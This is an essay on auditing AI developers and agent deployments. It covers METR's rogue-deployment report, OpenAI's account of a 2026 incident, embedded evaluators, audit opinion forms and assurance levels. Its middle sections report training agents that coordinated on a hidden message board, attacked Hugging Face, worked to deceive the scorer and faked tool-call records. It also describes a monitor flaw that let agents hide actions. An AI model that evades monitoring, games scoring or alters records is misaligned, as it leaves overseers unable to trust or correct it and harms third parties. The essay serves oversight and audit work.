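METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR investigated whether the agents these companies use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do and how staff used and monitored them. METR combined this with its own tests, published research and the findings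 of a red-team exercise inside Anthropic.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

The companies had no right to approve the published report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR also admits that it didn't design the exercise to hold companies firmly to account:

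- A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its private information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted this explicitly only if it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.
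- METR needs good relations with the companies, and this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way.

If companies withdrew without the public being told, METR's published findings could be unrepresentative even if they were all accurate. Suppose six companies had started and the two with the worst problems had left after seeing METR's private reports. Readers would get a fair assessment of the other four and might mistake it for an assessment of the industry. I know of no evidence that this happened, but under these terms the public might never find out if it did.

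Leaving out unflattering claims is easier to defend, because an auditor shouldn't publish what it can't support. But the auditor should hold flattering claims to the same standard.

The assessment was also soon out of date. It covered the period up to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May. A week before publication, an agent in training at OpenAI had left the first of the notes that became a message board. The July attack doesn't quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. But OpenAI hadn't allowed them to attack Hugging Face and didn't know they were doing so.

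### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

The attack is an unusual chance to test a developer's account of its own agents, because OpenAI described it several times and outsiders examined some of the same evidence. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, the day after it connected the attack to its models. It published a much longer report on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published their outside investigation.

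| Question | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | Outside investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents? | No number; "a combination of OpenAI models" | A "collective" of agents | About 700 in the attack |
| What did they want? | Solutions to the test | Mainly solutions, though some tried to deceive the scorer | Mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer |
| Were there earlier signs? | None mentioned | Yes, from May | Mostly outside its scope |
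| Did agents alter records? | Not mentioned | They tried, without affecting the logs that graders or monitors see | Small alterations in about 7% of transcripts |

#### Scale and earlier warnings

The agents' coordination through a message board was the main reason outside researchers found the incident so unusual, but OpenAI's July statement didn't mention it. According to OpenAI's August report, on 20 July, the day before the statement, responders had disabled 311 repositories used for the board. OpenAI did call its findings preliminary, and it described the board publicly at a security conference on 5 August.

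The statement was also incomplete about how OpenAI discovered the attack. OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally", which was accurate about the activity in its own systems. But according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

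Axios concluded from the August report that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The first was on 8 May, when an agent given an impossible spreadsheet task tried to attack the package service to get online. On 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. The company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

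These details are credible because they are embarrassing, but it is harder to tell whether the list is complete. The outside investigators covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their data came from 7 July or later, so they can't confirm what happened in May.

#### Motive

The outside investigators have the stronger evidence on the attack itself. Each task required the agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had broken into the target. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They no longer needed anyone else's solutions, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to deceive the scorer. METR and Redwood told Forlini that nearly all the agents' effort had gone into this problem (*OpenAI, independent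 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

OpenAI's explanation fits the earlier stages better. In May, agents were looking for missing files, and on 8 July some asked on the board for public material about their tests. The agents' aims may have changed once they could generate the flags.

The disagreement affects what OpenAI should fix. If agents break into other companies to steal answers, keeping the answers where agents can't reach them helps. That does nothing about agents that already have the answers and are trying to make their work look legitimate. For those agents, removing impossible tasks would probably help more.

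#### Altered records

OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, and that none of them affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. Yet Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave them. In one transcript, the agent appeared to run a harmless command, but the output came from a different, hidden command.

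Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use other logs, or if OpenAI hadn't observed these cases. An auditor would ask which logs OpenAI meant and compare them with the altered transcripts. The investigators found only alterations that were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

#### What the investigators didn't check

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions didn't cover how far the attackers had got into the systems, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims wasn't part of their job. The report mentions their work, so a hasty reader might assume that they had endorsed the rest of it.

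The investigators had better access than most outsiders get. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that this data was incomplete, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators estimate that the transcripts they received cover just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on that board. But they couldn't run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, and it limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

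The investigators' choice of AI assistant is a more serious weakness. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a change an agent had made to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol was lying to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

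### Corrections and disclosure counts

Developers sometimes correct their own claims. On 21 July, OpenAI described the more capable of the two models in the attack as "pre-release". A week later, it wrote that this model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The correction matters to customers because they could take "pre-release" to mean that the model was OpenAI's next product.

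But the July correction concerned only Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July a different internal model had regained administrator access to its package service. That model came from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, but had different post-training. The correction remains true, but a customer who had read it as covering all of OpenAI's recent security problems would have been wrong.

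OpenAI put its correction in a dated note above the original text, so readers can compare the two. Anthropic's admission that its side-task test was flawed appears in METR's review, where few customers are likely to look for it. An auditor could therefore ask a developer which of its published results it now thinks are wrong. An honest developer should find this easier to answer than a general question about accuracy.

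The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's CRFM research centre, scores the company item by item on what it discloses. Anthropic gets a 1 for disclosing how it acquires training data, based on a system card passage that lists sources such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who agreed to share their data.

Scores like this help customers find a developer's statements, but they don't show whether the statements are true. A total score can also hide what matters to a particular customer. The purchasing company, for example, would probably learn more from one well-documented figure on hidden instructions than from ten disclosures about training data.

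### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders who review a developer's report depend heavily on what the developer gives them. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company, can ask for records that nobody thought to provide. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing such evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

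#### What a first trial found

OpenAI had already tried something similar that summer. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

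This kind of flaw is hard to detect from a developer's published figures. A monitor might cover 99.9 percent of ordinary traffic and still miss an agent trying to avoid it.

The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

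#### Accenture and Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and Anthropic will pay for it. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. They also planned to invest jointly in a centre for developing new services based on Claude. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

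A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture doesn't seem to meet this standard. Its joint business with Anthropic is a bigger problem than the fee Anthropic pays it, since such fees are normal in auditing. If Accenture sells services built on Claude, a damaging finding about Claude could reduce Accenture's sales, even if Anthropic welcomed the finding. An Accenture team that used Claude to analyse Anthropic's records might also miss the same things Claude does.

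Anthropic acknowledges that standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding aren't settled, according to Tom's Guide. The company has also discussed trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

#### Access and the right to publish

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to an employee's. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, describes this as the highest of three tiers of outside evaluation. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, including one with Apollo Research, which will send a team of six for four months. The terms vary considerably:

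| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Code, documents and some staff | Broad summary; OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose this |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | No approval needed |
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an employee's | Anthropic can't block it but may request removals in narrow categories, which METR may describe |
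| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and some researchers | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's terms also allow it to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo has its own independent evidence. For example, if an engineer said that a monitor was off for two weeks in June, Apollo couldn't publish this if OpenAI wouldn't confirm it and Apollo couldn't find the logs. However, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers could then treat the refusal as evidence, as auditors do when managers refuse to sign a statement.

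thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge, since the evaluators get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use rather than employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord that it and five other companies signed in September. Both may be right, because the accord and the pledge were separate promises.

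Another objection is that the teams are too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks, which Anthropic uses as its comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could still thoroughly investigate a narrow claim, such as whether a particular monitor works, but they would have much more trouble supporting a broad claim that Anthropic's models are safe. A large firm like Accenture could send more people, but its business ties would make its conclusions less credible.

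According to Soni and Mehraj, the companies limit access mainly because evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors. This is a reasonable concern. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. During the summer trial, OpenAI protected its secrets by having staff accompany the evaluators and by giving them devices that never left the building. Measures like these make it harder to justify hiding that something was redacted, since a reader can learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

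## What opinion an auditor can give

METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still publish pages of objections to the reasoning behind it. By contrast, an accountant who reports to a bank or a board usually has to choose one of four standard forms of opinion, so that readers can compare companies.

Suppose the purchasing company states that the six controls on its risk map operated as described from March to May. In an unqualified opinion, the auditor concludes that this statement is correct in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts it except for a named matter. In an adverse opinion, the auditor concludes that the statement as a whole is materially wrong. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no opinion because there wasn't enough evidence to form one.

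The choice depends on whether the auditor found an error or couldn't get evidence, and on how much of the statement the problem affects:

| | Problem confined to part of the statement | Problem undermines the whole statement |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor couldn't get evidence about something material | Qualified | Disclaimer |

If an engineer switched off the check for duplicate invoices for nine days in March, about 3,000 invoices went unchecked. They probably included about 30 duplicates, worth $24,000. The lapse affects one of the six controls, so an auditor who considered it material would give a qualified opinion. If four of the controls had been off for most of the spring, the opinion would be adverse.

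A limit on scope, such as missing logs, never leads to an adverse opinion, because an auditor who hasn't seen the logs doesn't know that the controls failed. If only the delivery-note program's logs are missing, the auditor can qualify the opinion. If the company kept no logs for most of the controls before May, the auditor should disclaim an opinion. The company could then ask for a separate report on the payment limit alone, since the bank has its own records.

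US rules on internal control over financial reporting are stricter. Under the PCAOB's AS 2201, a material weakness leads to an adverse opinion, and an auditor who faces a restriction on scope has to disclaim an opinion or withdraw from the engagement. But the opinion covers a single date, so a fault the company repaired in March needn't affect an opinion as of December.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw "adverse inferences" when an AI company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. In the accountants' scheme, an auditor who was refused access would normally give a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. A refusal can reasonably make readers more suspicious, but it doesn't prove that a control failed.

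A company can also avoid a bad opinion by claiming less. If it leaves the duplicate check out of its statement, the auditor may be able to give an unqualified opinion on the other five controls. That opinion could be accurate, but a bank could still misread it as covering duplicates. The auditor should therefore say what the statement leaves out, and refuse the work if the omission would make the report misleading.

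### Why a narrow claim can be supported

The claim about March to May covers roughly 30,000 payments and 92 nights, all in the past. The auditor can compare every payment in the bank's records with the limit, check that the nightly programs ran each night, and plant errors to see whether the controls catch them. Each control also has a written description, so the auditor knows what would count as a failure.

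The claim "the agent is safe" has no such description. It also covers future invoices, future forgery attempts and behaviour that nobody has listed. If the company defined "safe" as causing no loss above 10,000 dollars in the next year, the criterion would be clear, but the evidence would still come from last year's model, memory and attackers.

Richard and colleagues, who studied tests of agents for military command, divide the problem into a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument for the company's narrow claim is short because the auditor examined the controls that were in use during the period. The argument for the claim of safety has to generalize from a limited set of tests to everything the agent might do. Richard and colleagues found that documented testing practice doesn't support broad claims about how a whole system behaves, but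 could support narrower ones as methods mature.

A narrow opinion may not be worth much. All six controls could work as described while the agent splits a 12,000-dollar invoice into three payments to stay under the payment limit. The company can reduce this problem by also asking the auditor to conclude whether the controls are designed to deal with the listed risks. The auditor would then report that the limit doesn't stop split payments. If nobody had listed the risk that copies of the agent might teach each other to underpay suppliers, neither conclusion would cover it. The auditor can say that the list may be incomplete, but can't say how much is missing.

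### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers can learn little about the developer's model from an opinion on the company's controls. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the developers themselves. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
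| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; the model, its written reasoning, filters the auditor can switch off, and the company's written statements | The auditor found no evidence in three weeks that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's workings, samples of logs, decision records and interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
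| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring and the right to examine anything | The company ran no undeclared training above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | The company kept to a limit on computing power, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating; hardware that somebody compromised before delivery | Perhaps late 2027 |

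The two dates in 2027 depended on significant investment soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

By late 2026, some outside evaluators had time or access close to the AAL-2 level, such as Apollo, which had four months at OpenAI. But AAL-2 also covers a company's practices more broadly. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo could answer both questions well and still have little to say about the rest of OpenAI's controls.

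The higher levels are meant to stop auditors from judging a whole company by one part of it. A developer may control its public product well while its staff use a riskier internal version with wider permissions, or while the model's weights are easy to steal. An auditor who examined only the public product would be right about that product, but a reader could easily take the result as a verdict on the developer.

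#### Cost, secrecy and skills

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars and an AAL-2 audit a million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits could cost several million a year. In the earlier example, hidden instructions cost the purchasing company at most 98,000 dollars a year, so it couldn't justify paying for even the cheapest of these audits itself. But one audit of the developer can serve all its customers. If 1,000 customers shared the cost of a million-dollar audit, each would pay 1,000 dollars. Cost is therefore a weak objection to auditing the largest developers, but a stronger one for small developers with few customers.

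Secrecy is harder, because deeper access lets more people leak or steal something valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises, giving them monitored devices and dividing sensitive material among them. The auditor needs secrecy too, since a developer that sees the tests could train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried a method that uses secure hardware to protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

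The shortage of skilled people may be the hardest problem. An audit of a developer needs experts in AI testing, computer security and governance, and few firms have all three. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in specialists from other firms. But at AAL-2 and above, they also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which would exclude some of the people who know the most about frontier models. More money would help train auditors, but they would still need time to gain experience. AI tools can do some of the reading, but they may miss the same problems as the model being audited.

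### Internal audit at AI developers

A developer's internal auditors, who report to its board, could do some of this work. Gomez and colleagues compare options for what these auditors would examine, who would employ them, how often they would work and what they could see. They base the comparison on auditing standards and earlier research rather than on trials at a developer.

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They also do nothing to stop someone from stealing the model. Auditors with ordinary IT skills can audit the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response. Audits of governance are the cheapest and interfere least with development. Combining all three costs the most, but a weakness that one audit misses may show up in another. At OpenAI in June 2026, for example,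 an alert about the message board didn't reach the leaders responsible for incident response. A test of the model wouldn't have revealed this, but an auditor who followed a few alerts through the company might have found it.

An in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm, but its independence is easier to doubt. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an internal chief audit executive hire outside specialists and decide how much each of them needs to see. This works only if the executive can report bad news without losing their job, which may be difficult in a fast-moving company still run by its founders.

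Annual audits are common elsewhere, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. A yearly audit of models would find about three new ones each time. Quarterly or continuous audits would be more up to date but take more of the safety staff's time, so Gomez and colleagues recommend different schedules for different subjects.

Auditors could start with organisation charts and written policies, and go on to incident records, interviews, logs and code. The later sources give better evidence, but a leak of them would do more damage. A developer could give auditors time-limited access to the most sensitive material, or have them read it in a closed environment. An auditor who saw only policies could report that the company has a rule for stopping dangerous test runs, but not whether anyone follows it.

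### Limiting and assigning what remains unknown

Even a good audit leaves some questions open. An auditor can tell the purchasing company's managers what the evidence supports, but the managers have to decide whether to use the agent and accept the remaining risk. Richard and colleagues separate testing and evaluation from this decision, which usually belongs to somebody outside the testing organisation.

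A company can start by limiting the agent to tasks that somebody has tested. It could let the agent handle only dollar invoices from existing suppliers and send the rest to staff. Richard and colleagues call such a boundary a "bounded mission envelope". They also want testers to judge the agent's whole course of action, because an agent may pay the right amount without checking the delivery note. Since results vary from run to run, testers should measure and report the variation.

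Software or a third party can enforce limits on what the agent does. The agent pays out about $264,000 on a normal day, but it could pay out as much as $1.65 million. If the bank enforced a daily cap of $400,000, ordinary work could continue on most days, and the largest possible daily loss would fall by about three-quarters.

Some evidence about an agent can come only from using it, so Richard and colleagues suggest introducing agents in stages. In the first month, the purchasing agent might pay only invoices of up to 500 dollars. If there were 4,000 of these and the agent got 1 percent wrong, the company could lose at most 20,000 dollars. If the agent handled all 10,000 invoices with the full limit of 5,000 dollars, the same error rate could cost 500,000 dollars. The company could raise the limit after checking 300 randomly chosen payments and finding no errors. Richard and colleagues describe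 the decision to use an agent as a "continuing act", because later evidence can reverse it.

For questions that nobody can answer yet, they recommend expiry conditions and named owners. A new model or tool should trigger the retests described earlier, but the company should also set a date, such as 31 August, to allow for gradual changes in the agent's memory. The head of accounts might own the risk that a forger could win the agent's trust over several emails. Naming an owner means somebody has to decide whether to test for the forgery, although it doesn't make the forgery less likely. The owner also needs the power to stop the agent.

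Richard and colleagues didn't assess whether people can supervise agents well enough to do this. They warn that having a person in charge isn't evidence of effective oversight. If the company's plan depends on the head of accounts noticing trouble, the auditor should also test whether they would, for example by planting a suspicious email exchange.

### What developers have promised, and by which criteria

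Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it creates no new regulatory requirements. Each company promised internal controls over its models, a team to check them, assessments by an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

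Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outsider assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This is mainly a test of operating effectiveness, measured against the company's own intentions. If a company intends its monitor to review agents' actions 30 minutes after they happen, a monitor that does so is operating as intended. An auditor would have to look further to say whether 30 minutes is too long.

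National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications, independence rules or test methods for auditors, and doesn't require anyone to publish the results. The government hasn't appointed a common auditor either, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, so the six companies could hire six auditors who do very different work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor calls for rules partly to protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

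On 3 December, the White House announced dates for the companies' commitments. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and committed to minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes a further promise to announce, by the end of December, a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment, but a company could make that announcement without having any new controls in place.

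The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards. Auditors can use the time to learn how the companies work, but they can't conclude that a company met standards that don't exist yet. In the meantime, they could use other criteria, such as the developer's published safety framework. Once the standards exist, auditors will need to check that they are specific, complete and unbiased enough to use. For example, "Staff stop a test run within ten minutes of an agent reaching an outside system" would be a good criterion, but "Staff respond promptly to alerts" would be too vague.

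The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives boards a larger role. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires developers that sign the code to document who is responsible for assessing how they identify, reduce and monitor systemic risks. The results of these assessments go to the board or an equivalent body.

| Text | What developers promise | Criteria for an auditor |
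|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, a checking team, an outside assessor and a board committee | Whether controls work as the company intended |
| Milestones of 3 December | An external auditor by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January | Possibly the new standards, if they are specific enough |
| EU code, eighth commitment | A documented assignment of responsibility, with reports to the board | Whether the company assigned the work and reported the results, but not how well a particular control should work |

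None of these promises concerns the purchasing company's own controls. The company's auditor can use the descriptions in the risk-to-control map as criteria, and should attach them to the report so that readers can judge whether the company chose criteria that are easy to meet.

### A model opinion on the purchasing agent

The following example assumes that the company had removed the agent's permission to edit the supplier file before March. The facts are invented.

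> To the company's board and its bank
>
> We examined the company's statement that six controls over its purchasing agent operated as described from 1 March to 31 May 2026. The company is responsible for the statement and the controls. Our criteria were the control descriptions in its risk-to-control map of 1 March, which we attach.
>
> Qualified opinion: In our opinion, except for the lapse described below, the six controls operated as described in all material respects throughout the period. We give reasonable assurance.
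>
> Reason for the qualification: An engineer switched off the check for duplicate invoices from 9 to 17 March. The company later found 28 duplicate payments from those days, worth 22,400 dollars.
>
> Scope and version: The agent used version 4.1 of the developer's model and the instructions that the company approved on 20 February. We compared all 30,000 payments in the bank's records with the payment limit. We traced 300 randomly chosen payments to orders and deliveries and found no errors. We also planted cases to test each control in each month.
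>
> Reliance on the developer: The developer told us in writing that it did not change the model during the period. The company's weekly tests showed no sudden change. We did not examine the model's training or the developer's own tests.
>
> What we did not test: We did not test how the agent responds to a forger over a long email exchange, or how several copies behave when left for days with invoices they cannot match. We give no opinion on whether the list of risks is complete or whether the agent is safe.
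>
> Later use: The developer replaced version 4.1 on 9 June. This report is not evidence about the agent's judgment after that date. The head of accounts is responsible for deciding which tests to repeat.
>
> Signed by the responsible auditor, 30 June 2026

Finding no errors in the 300 sampled payments is still compatible with an error rate of about 1 percent, or 300 wrong payments over the three months. The auditor could add this to the report without changing the opinion, since a bank might otherwise read "no errors" as meaning that the agent made none.

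The auditor's opinion on the controls doesn't depend on the developer's statement, because all six controls work outside the model. If the developer had refused to confirm the version, the auditor could have reported the refusal and reached the same opinion. But if the company had instead claimed that "version 4.1 matches invoices correctly at least 99 percent of the time", the auditor would need good evidence of which version handled each payment. If only the developer could supply that evidence and refused, the auditor would have to disclaim an opinion on that claim.
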